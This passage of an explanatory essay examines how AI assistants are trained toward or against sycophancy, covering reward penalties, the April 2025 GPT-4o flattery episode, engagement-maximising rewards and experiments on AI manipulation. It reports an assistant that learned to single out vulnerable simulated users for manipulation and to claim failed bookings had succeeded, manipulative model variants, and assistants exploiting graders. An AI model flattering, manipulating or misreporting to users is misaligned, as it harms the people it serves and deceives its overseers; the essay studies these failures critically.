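If the ratings favour agreement, a developer can subtract points from replies that agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement on a given prompt:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

If every flattering reply leads by 0.20 points, the penalty is 0.20 and flattery stays at 30%. In the example where raters reject one flattering reply in ten, the penalty rises with the pressure, from zero at 0.05, where flattery is declining anyway, to 0.30 at 1 and 0.38 at 5.

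Of all the ways to stop flattery from increasing, this penalty changes the result of ordinary training least. It doesn't alter the relative probabilities of any two flattering replies, or of any two candid ones. However, it doesn't reduce flattery below its starting rate of 30%. A developer would also need a way to detect agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong, which is easier to judge for a quiz question than for a business plan. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also describe a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. They did not train an assistant with either version.

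In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a reward model's internal activity, using about 400 labelled examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. They multiplied the probe's sycophancy score by a constant and subtracted the result from the reward.

The researchers tested the penalty on feedback about 300 poems. The user said that he liked or disliked each poem, and they measured how much this changed the assistant's verdict. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies with UltraRM, a reward model trained on a mixture of human and AI preferences, made the feedback more sycophantic. The same procedure with the penalty made it less sycophantic.

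A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and more with it. All its training preferences came from AI, which may explain the difference, though it was also smaller. Papadatos and Freedman also found that an assistant trained by reinforcement learning on Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than its starting model, so results from choosing among replies do not always carry over to training.

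Penalising one trait can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant with a penalty on long replies. The strongest penalty cut the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), but the assistant expressed more confidence and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy about where they started.

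The assistant in that experiment did not become significantly more sycophantic, and nobody knows whether a penalty on agreement would have comparable side effects, such as needless disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found that none had reported enough to rule out replacing one bias with another. They recommend testing the assistant after optimisation and measuring traits the penalty did not target. Scoring a fixed set of replies with the reward model can't reveal the problem, because it appears only once the assistant starts to produce different replies.

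### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how the balance between rewards can shift. The company combines many signals in training, including whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its written principles. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals, changed the model's memory and used more recent data. OpenAI concluded afterwards that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

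A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores flattery 0.10 points lower than candour, while thumbs ratings score it 0.20 points higher. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and thumbs ratings have 30%, flattery trails by 0.01 points and slowly declines. With equal weights, it leads by 0.05 points. At a pressure of 10, this lead raises flattery from 30% to 41%, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or scores.

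OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers who tried the update before launch did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Two days after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The full withdrawal began the next day and took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, described the withdrawn model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

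The episode fits the growth formula but hardly tests it, because OpenAI did not report what would have happened without the thumbs data. The company also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

OpenAI then changed how it approves models. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them, give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback, and let users choose between personalities.

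By August, OpenAI was also training against sycophancy directly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If the same grader supplied both the training reward and these measurements, some of the improvement could come from flattery the grader missed.

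## Training on what moves people

OpenAI's grader scores the text of a reply. A developer could instead measure how a reply affects the people who read it. Suppose an experiment shows that users are 10 percentage points more likely to choose a reply about their business plan if it contains praise. The developer could reward that influence, which would train the assistant to praise more. Or they could treat it as a warning, examine how the praise influences users, and subtract points if it does so by illegitimate means such as exaggeration.

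Clicks, hearts and return visits already serve as rewards in this sense, and there is a serious case for using them.

### The case for following people's choices

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. This approach, called revealed preference, requires only that choices be consistent. For example, someone who picks tea when coffee is on offer should not pick coffee another time when tea is on offer. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that this consistency depends only on the choices, whatever the motive behind them.

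Most economists did not go as far as Samuelson, but Gul and Pesendorfer defended a similar view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). In a later version, which Hausman (2012) quotes, they wrote that the standard approach treats "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms.

One argument for applying this approach to assistants is that people can claim a preference without giving anything up. The woman with the bicycle plan loses nothing by saying that she hates flattery. If she pays for a subscription or spends an evening using an assistant, she gives up other uses of that money or time, so her behaviour is harder to dismiss as insincere.

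Following her choices also shows her a kind of respect. A developer who overrides them on expert advice assumes that the expert knows better than she does what is good for her, but the expert doesn't know whether she has already fixed the flaw. Giving people what they choose doesn't require a theory of how they ought to live.

The argument that people give something up when they choose applies better to money and time than to ratings, since clicking on reply A takes a rater as little effort as saying she dislikes flattery. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition alone also gives a developer no reason to train on choices. If "utility" just means whatever ranking fits her choices, saying that reply A gave her more utility only repeats that she chose it. The developer still has to assume that what people choose is good for them.

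In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen attacked that assumption, objecting that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done, and actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions might choose consistently but would be "a bit of a fool" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

Sen's main counterexample is commitment, which he distinguishes from sympathy. If hearing about torture makes you ill, you benefit from stopping it, and your concern is sympathy. If it does not make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act, your concern is commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that a committed person may choose an outcome she does not personally prefer.

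Ordinary manners can have the same effect. In another of Sen's examples, a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. His choices alone look inconsistent, but they make sense once we know he is being polite. Politeness also kept some people answering a companion chatbot's clingy farewells.

Sen's argument concerns people who follow a principle even when doing so leaves them worse off. The woman set a principle aside for a pleasant reply, so the argument does not show that her click was a mistake. To judge whether her choice served her, a developer needs some account of how impulse affects choice.

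### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan give such an account in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare an online platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will take it away. The platform in their model likewise tries to make users happy, but it can only observe how long they stay.

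The model divides the user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. She works through a series of items, such as posts, videos or an assistant's replies. As long as she still has a use for them, each item is worth v on average to her reflective self, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, she wants another with probability q. Otherwise she has what she came for and wants to leave.

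Her impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of her. With probability p, which I will call the pull, it carries her on to the next item whether or not her reflective self wants to continue. The expected length of a session, in items, is

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and her expected welfare, judged by her reflective self, is

$$\text{welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

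In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers those she consumes only on impulse. She gets no value from the impulse items, and with each one she gives up the W she could have gained elsewhere. If the welfare formula gives a negative number, she stays away, and both length and welfare are zero.

Suppose each useful reply is worth 1.5, her time elsewhere is worth 1, and q is 0.9. She then wants ten replies on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the replies become harder to resist.

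| Pull (p) | Replies she wants | Replies read on impulse | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | – | – | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A developer who rewards session length will raise the pull to 5/6, where using the assistant is no better for her than not using it. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that this always happens if the pull is the only thing the platform can change. The developer sees only steady improvement until then, but if the pull rises any further, the user goes "cold turkey" and the sessions stop.

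Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the assistant had more to offer, so that she wanted 14 replies and felt no pull, her session would be as long as in the third row, but her welfare would be 7 instead of 1. The developer could not use session length to tell the two cases apart.

Some qualities, perhaps including warmth, make a reply both harder to resist and more valuable. Suppose the value of each useful reply is 1.5 plus the pull. Her welfare then rises from 5 to about 9.7 as the pull rises to 0.68, and her sessions grow to about 12 replies. Beyond that point her welfare falls, reaching zero at a pull of 0.93, when sessions last about 24 replies. In this example, removing all the warmth would hurt her, but maximising session length would add far more warmth than is good for her.

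Padding can lengthen sessions without any impulse. If the assistant spreads its advice over 20 thinner replies worth 1.2 each, the session doubles in length and her welfare falls from 5 to 4. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. The paper proves that whenever the longest sessions are not the best for the user, they involve either more pull or more items of lower value.

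A developer could look for excess pull by asking users how long they had wanted to stay. If the woman wanted ten replies and read 14, the four extra replies imply a pull of 0.8. Her stated judgement would then help the developer interpret her behaviour. But simply minimising unwanted time would be a mistake, because it is also zero when she never opens the app.

In the model, the reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject the idea of a rational self hidden inside each person.

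It also assumes that she knows how much a visit will benefit her. Suppose the pull is really 0.9 but she believes it is 0.8. She expects to gain 1 point per visit, but stays for 19 replies on average and loses 4 points. Because she keeps coming back, the developer never sees the sudden drop that would have alerted them. People who underestimate their own susceptibility therefore lose the protection that quitting gives them in the model.

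### Rewards that change the person

In the two-selves model, the platform changes its content but the user's tastes stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI can change those tastes. In the paper's model, a person evaluates each of the AI's actions from a current "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's actions can change that state, and so change how the person evaluates later actions.

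Their example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes this and scores it at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, the plan with the highest total is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective of this kind.

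An assistant could gain in the same way by wearing down the woman's dislike of flattery. After a year of praise, she might find a candid assistant cold and rate it badly. She would rate the flattering assistant higher because her standards had changed, but a developer who rewarded influence would see only the higher ratings.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to whose evaluation should count. All of them had problems.

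| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI can gain by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The AI holds her to old preferences, or changes her while pursuing them |
| The person as she would have been at each moment without the AI | The AI does not help her improve on those preferences, and may still change her |
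| The person at each moment, with the AI barred from influencing her preferences | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait can still win, and the AI is less capable |
| One version of the person, singled out as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still lead her away from it |
| Every version she could become, each of which must find the AI no worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

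The third row may be surprising, but an AI that serves a person's original wishes can still have a reason to change him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet. His assistant encourages him to become one, and he then finds he hates the life.

Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF closest to the objectives in the second and sixth rows. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so by the time the woman clicks on reply A, the praise has already affected her. Shortening the period over which the AI plans does not solve this, because even a single reply can flatter someone.

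The mathematics also cannot determine which changes are bad. If the example used bookkeeping lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and the woman hated them at first but later valued them, all of Bob's numbers could stay the same. Most people would approve of the lessons, but the scores don't capture their reasons.

These examples prove that a reward can favour changing or manipulating people, but not that a model will learn to do so in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether one would, using Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards. They trained it on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other AI models, in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky choices and politics.

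Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The assistant encouraged the destructive wishes of users who rewarded it for doing so, and told people that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations vulnerable, by describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest.

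A developer looking at average effects could easily miss this, since 49 in 50 users would have had a normal conversation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration either. Extra safety training and filtering by AI judges helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers created users who would reward manipulation and gave the assistant clues to who they were, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would respond this way. But it does show that an assistant can learn to single such people out without being instructed to. A developer who rewards influence therefore needs to know what happens to the most susceptible users as well as the average one.

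### Influence as a warning sign

A developer who wants to treat influence as a warning sign first has to say which influence is illegitimate. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that a person can examine, and manipulation as bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. They consider manipulation a harm in itself, even when it fails, and a further harm when it changes the person's beliefs or behaviour to their disadvantage.

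If manipulative wording reliably predicted such changes, developers could penalise the wording without experimenting on people. The researchers tested this link in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of information cards, and gave their view again. The model's replies and the cards both supported one side.

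Some participants talked to a version of the model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had the same hidden goal but was given no instructions to manipulate and was told not to deceive anyone. An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, which the study calls cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

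The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet on policy questions, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Both did better than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to sign a petition.

In the investment task, instructing the model to manipulate led more people to strengthen their initial view, but not to reverse it. In the supplement task, it led more people to switch sides. Without those instructions, the model was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views about supplements. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a penalty based on experiments in one country may not suit another.

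The results for individual cues were also hard to interpret. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. The team revised these exploratory correlations after finding an error in its data filtering, and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The model may also have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

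A penalty on cues would therefore punish many attempts that don't work, which is reasonable if manipulation is wrong in itself. But it could also leave much of the assistant's influence untouched, which might be right, since people may have been responding to good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion in which the amount of factual information mattered more than personalisation or model size. A developer who penalised all influence would discourage some of the most informative replies.

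The study is also relevant to the argument that costly acts reveal what people really want. Participants could give up part of a bonus, worth $3 in the US, to an organisation that shared their final view of the policy. Talking to the model made them more likely to sign a petition but not significantly more likely to donate, which suggests that having to give up money protects people somewhat against influence. In the investment task, however, the model made people more willing to stake a smaller bonus on their chosen strategy. The sums were small and the bet could have paid off, but people's willingness to put money behind a view does not show that they would have held it without the AI.

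### Influence towards good and bad choices

A smaller experiment shows why the direction of influence matters as well as its size. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people faced hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one best option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with an assistant.

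One assistant tried to benefit the user, and another had a hidden goal of steering her towards a harmful option. A third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics. Each total in the table is the sum of the two kinds of switch.

| | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases:** switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
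| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Total | 60.0% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Participants who found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| **Emotional problems:** switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Total | 41.0% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Participants who found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

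For purchases, the neutral assistant changed almost as many decisions as the manipulative ones. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the neutral assistant's harmful switches, 35.8%, which would nearly eliminate the difference in totals. A penalty on the size of influence would therefore treat an assistant that helped people find the best product much like one that talked them out of it.

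User ratings would have given little warning. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful, and for emotional problems the assistant with only a hidden goal was rated about as highly as the neutral one. Some participants noticed an ulterior motive without being asked, most often when the assistant used tactics to influence their purchases (28.9%). Giving the assistant a list of tactics made little difference to how many decisions it changed, so in this experiment too, obvious techniques were a poor indication of how much the assistant influenced people.

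### How a penalty could spare honest persuasion

Sabour and colleagues wrote the options themselves, so they knew which switches were harmful. A developer seldom knows this about a real decision, but could still try to separate the effect of a suspect tactic from the effect of the facts.

Suppose that a reply explaining the repair costs leads 40 of 100 users to rework a business plan like the woman's. With an added false warning that they must decide tonight, the same reply leads 55 to do so. The developer could subtract points in proportion to the difference:

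$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \times (0.55 - 0.40) = 0.15\lambda$$

Here λ sets how severe the penalty is. The reply that only gives the facts receives no penalty, however persuasive it is. The developer could also add a small fixed penalty for the false warning itself, so that manipulation is penalised even when it fails. None of these studies trained an assistant with such a penalty. Testing every reply on people would be impractical, so the developer would have to train a model to predict the difference, and the assistant could learn to exploit that model's errors.

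Somebody also has to decide which tactics are suspect. Learning that every new customer adds to her losses may well frighten the woman, but she has good reason to be. An AI judge that penalised all appeals to fear would push the assistant towards leaving out bad news. The judge would need to check whether the threat is real and whether the reply describes it in proportion.

The list of tactics can also be too short. Akbulut and colleagues tracked eight cues, but flattery was not among them, so reply A could pass their check despite its exaggerated praise. They chose the cues after consulting experts on threats to people's ability to deliberate, and the list suits arguments about public policy better than feedback on someone's own work. An assistant trained against those eight cues alone might use more flattery, much as the assistant that Lamparth and colleagues trained to be brief became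 more confident.

Carroll and colleagues suggest another way to spare good influence, which does not require a list of tactics. It is the last objective in their table, and it allows influence only if every version of the person would find the AI's behaviour at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\text{AI's behaviour}) \ge EU_\theta(\text{inaction}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

EU is expected utility, and θ is any cognitive state that the person could end up in. Explaining the repair costs could pass this test. Whether the woman then reworks the plan or abandons it, she may prefer having heard about the costs to having heard nothing. A campaign to make her enjoy flattery fails the test because she objects to it now, even if she would later be glad of it.

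But the same rule forbids the bookkeeping lessons if she doesn't want them today, even if she would be grateful for them in a year. Every version of her has a veto, including one whose preferences come from ignorance or a passing mood. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings only inaction would satisfy the rule. A developer who wants to allow the lessons but rule out the flattery could start by asking her which kinds of influence she objects to, before the assistant has had a chance to change her answer.

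## Training on what people say they disapprove of

A developer who asks the woman which kinds of influence she objects to, and trains on her answer, treats her opinion of flattery as better evidence than her click. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's opinion of her own desires should carry more authority than the desires themselves. Their arguments offer reasons to side with the opinion in some cases and with the desire in others, but they don't settle what is good for her, because most of these philosophers were writing about free will and moral responsibility.

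### Desires people would rather not act on

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. In his best-known example, an unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to resist it, and he cares which desire wins. When the craving wins, Frankfurt wrote, the addict can say that "a force other than his own" moved him.

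Frankfurt compared the unwilling addict with two others. One is glad of his craving. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires wins. All three take the drug, so a record of their behaviour would not distinguish them. Three raters could likewise all click on reply A, though one wishes that praise did not sway her, another is happy that it does, and the third has never thought about it. On Frankfurt's account, only the first rater's click conflicts with what she wants to be moved by, so a developer should record B as the preferred reply in her pair. For the third rater, the developer has only the click to use.

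Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is only another desire. If the craving has no special authority, it is unclear why the wish to resist it should have any, and a third-order desire supporting the second would raise the same question. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson found this arbitrary because it does not explain why a commitment at that level should count for more than one at any other.

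Watson instead distinguished wanting something from judging it worthwhile. A person's values, in his sense, are the principles and ends that she would describe "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making up a good life. She can crave something and see no good in it. Her values concern things like work, money and friendship, not her own desires, so they don't lead to an endless series of desires about desires.

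The two accounts suggest different questions for a rater. On Frankfurt's account, a developer would ask the woman whether she wants praise to influence her choice. On Watson's, the developer would ask how much she values praise for her plan compared with learning about the repair costs. She might answer that she values encouragement a little and correct figures far more, which gives the developer a comparison as well as a verdict. However, someone filling in a feedback form between meetings may not be cool-headed or free of self-deception.

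### When the principle is the mistake

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call such cases inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement, and usually that judgement is sound. Huck's case is inverse because his judgement is wrong and he does the right thing by acting against it.

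Nomy Arpaly developed the argument in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. According to *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007), she holds that people deserve praise when they respond to the features that actually make an action right. Huck can do that while believing he is doing wrong. Metapsychology's review of the book adds that acting against one's judgement may even be rational, for instance when the judgement rests on ignorance or bias.

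Training a model on Huck's stated principle would teach it to hand Jim over. Similarly, suppose a manager says he disapproves of soft advice because he thinks sentiment has no place in business. He asks an assistant how to dismiss an employee who has been ill, and he keeps choosing the reply that suggests meeting her in person and giving her an extra month's pay. His choices are a better guide than his principle, so the developer should keep them as labels.

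In other cases the desire is harmless. A man whose parents taught him that all praise breeds vanity might feel guilty whenever he picks a reply that says his short story opens well. If the story does open well, the praise is accurate, and a label based on his disapproval would deprive him of useful encouragement without protecting him from anything. So the developer has no reason to count his guilt against the reply.

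Arpaly and Schroeder propose judging people by the "whole self", where an attitude counts for more the deeper it runs and the less it conflicts with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. The woman's dislike of flattery would probably run deeper if it came from years with a boss who surrounded himself with yes-men than if it came from something she read last week. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* criticises a related family of theories, which hold people responsible for conduct that reveals their true values, and concludes that defenders of these theories should stop talking about real selves.

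A developer can leave that dispute open and ask why the person disapproves. People usually object to flattery for the good reason that it can hide something they need to know. That reason applies to reply A if the woman has missed the flaw in her plan, but not to accurate praise for a short story. Feedback forms should therefore collect the reason along with the disapproval.

### From a principle to a reward

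The most direct way to turn disapproval into training data is to ask raters to mark a specific fault. DeepMind did this in 2022 with a chatbot called Sparrow. Raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. DeepMind trained one model to predict these judgements and another to predict which replies people preferred, and it used both to reward Sparrow.

For the business plan, suppose that 45% of raters mark reply A as flattering and 5% mark reply B. Reply A starts with its lead of 0.20 points from the raters' choices, and the developer subtracts a penalty in proportion to the marks:

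$$\text{A's lead} = 0.20 - \lambda\,(0.45 - 0.05) = 0.20 - 0.40\lambda$$

Reply B scores higher if λ is greater than 0.5. The raters supply both the choices and the marks, but someone at the company has to choose λ, which sets how much the raters' disapproval weighs relative to their attraction. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived would not determine λ, because it only stops agreement from increasing.

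An AI judge can apply the same rule to far more replies than people can, but the rubric has to be sound. The rubrics that raised sycophancy showed that asking for supportive replies can undermine a rule against flattery.

Developers can also teach a model the rules themselves. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. It has four main steps:

1. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant rules. It writes out its reasoning about how they apply, followed by a reply.
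2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
3. The developers train the assistant on the remaining examples but leave the rules out of the prompts, so that it learns to recall and apply them unaided.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the rules scores new replies. It does not see the assistant's reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the assistant to make it look good.

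Nobody chooses between two replies in any of these steps, so a rater's weakness for praise can't directly affect what the model learns from them. It could still affect the model through other stages of training. OpenAI developed the method for safety rules. It says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution, and that different kinds of behaviour often need different techniques. The four steps therefore show how a developer could teach a rule against flattery, but OpenAI may teach its own rule differently.

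### OpenAI's rule on sycophancy

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, the rule on sycophancy says the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time" (OpenAI, 2025). The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. When people ask for a critique of their work, the assistant should give constructive feedback and act as a "firm sounding board". A related rule forbids white lies told to make someone feel better.

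The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version reorganises the guidance around underlying values because models increasingly face situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

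The updated Model Spec also covers conflicts between a user's click and their considered judgement. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. It also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The assistant can raise that possibility, but it should not act as if the user had already changed her mind.

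Each rule in the Spec has an authority level, which determines who can override it. In the 2025 version, the sycophancy rule is at the user level, so a user can override it, but only by saying so. Mowshowitz reports that user-level principles still work this way. The woman can therefore get a pep talk by asking for one, but the assistant should not treat her evident enjoyment of praise as a request for more. No user or developer can override the 2025 rule against relationships that undermine a user's ties to other people. OpenAI evidently thinks people may choose to be flattered, but that an assistant should not encourage isolation even on request.

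The company also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that does the user no good. In principle, this rules out the reward for session length in the two-selves model.

Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the GPT-4o update as an example of a model breaking its developer's own specification. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind a new rule, teach the opposite by accident, miss unusual situations, or produce good answers for reasons that don't hold in other situations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) released tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, to track such gaps.

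The rule also reflects OpenAI's disapproval of flattery, which may differ from the woman's. Dozens of employees have written parts of the Spec, anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI considers public comments, but its users do not vote on the rule.

### Answers that look good and cost nothing

Some people may condemn flattery because they would be embarrassed to admit that they like it. Survey researchers can estimate how common this is with a list experiment. Half the participants see four harmless statements about how they use an assistant, and the other half see the same four plus "I like it when the assistant flatters me". Everyone reports only how many statements are true, so nobody has to admit to a particular one.

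Suppose the averages are 1.9 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one. The difference of 0.4 implies that about 40% of people like being flattered. If only 15% say so when a researcher asks them directly, then about 25% like it but hide it. The method can't identify these people, so it can't correct any one person's label. But a developer could use it to decide how far to trust stated disapproval in general, and so how high to set λ.

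Publishing the rules is another safeguard. OpenAI says it publishes the Spec so that people can inspect, criticise and help improve it, and that it has made many changes in response to feedback. A criticism can be sound even if the person making it wants to look good. Somebody who secretly enjoys flattery can still point out that praise hid a loss of 6 pounds a month on every subscriber. Public debate is a less reliable way to learn how many people want flattery, because those who enjoy it most may be the least willing to defend it under their own names.

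Condemning flattery takes as little effort as clicking on it, but a researcher can add a trade-off to the question. He could offer the woman a setting that removes flattery but also withholds one deserved compliment in twenty, then one in five, then one in two. If she accepts the setting at one in five and refuses it at one in two, he has learned roughly what share of deserved compliments she would give up to avoid flattery. Her answers would be stronger evidence if the setting then took effect.

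People can also condemn flattery when banning it would hurt only other people. Someone who thinks she is immune to praise loses nothing by demanding an assistant that never offers it, but a lonelier user might lose a good deal. Researchers should therefore ask people what they want from their own assistant separately from what rules they want for everyone. A default that users can override also helps, because those who want encouragement can ask for it. If few do, that is only weak evidence that they agree with the default, because people tend to leave settings alone.

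### One word, many cases

Nearly everyone might agree that assistants should not flatter but disagree about which replies are flattering. One rater might count only false praise as flattery, another any unrequested praise, and a third agreement with the user. OpenAI accepts that a value such as honesty is too general to settle every case, and wants the Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

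An example from OpenAI's 2025 version shows that sycophancy can mean more than agreement. A user shares a definition of the US electoral college and says that it seems "kind of bad". In one unacceptable reply, the assistant calls the definition great and says it would change nothing. OpenAI labels this reply sycophantic, even though it contradicts the user's opinion. A rater who took sycophancy to mean agreement would probably have accepted it. In the acceptable reply, the assistant describes the definition as accurate and short, then lists what a fuller one could include.

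The obvious remedy is to ask people about particular replies. OpenAI says readers should be able to tell whether an answer to a realistic prompt clearly follows or breaks the rules, even if some cases remain a matter of judgement. It also reports that its staff can often agree once they have written down the trade-offs precisely.

A specific complaint is also easier to act on. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the curiosity hook in the companion-app experiments. Engagement data would have favoured these teasers, and a general rule against manipulation might have missed them, but a developer who identifies the phrasing can search for it.

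The examples have to be difficult enough to be useful. Mowshowitz complains that several principles would support the same answer in many of the new examples in the October 2026 version, so they don't show what to do when principles conflict. Similarly, a reply that praises a hopeless plan and also invents a market survey would be a poor test of a rule against flattery, because everyone would reject it for the made-up survey.

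Asking about particular replies also brings back the problem that stated disapproval was supposed to avoid, because a compliment on the woman's own plan may win her over before she judges it. A researcher could show her a reply to someone else's plan, but onlookers may judge a compliment differently from the person who receives it. A reasonable compromise is to let her decide the rule using other people's cases before applying it to her own. If she then wants an exception for herself, she should have to give a reason.

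### Losing the warmth with the flattery

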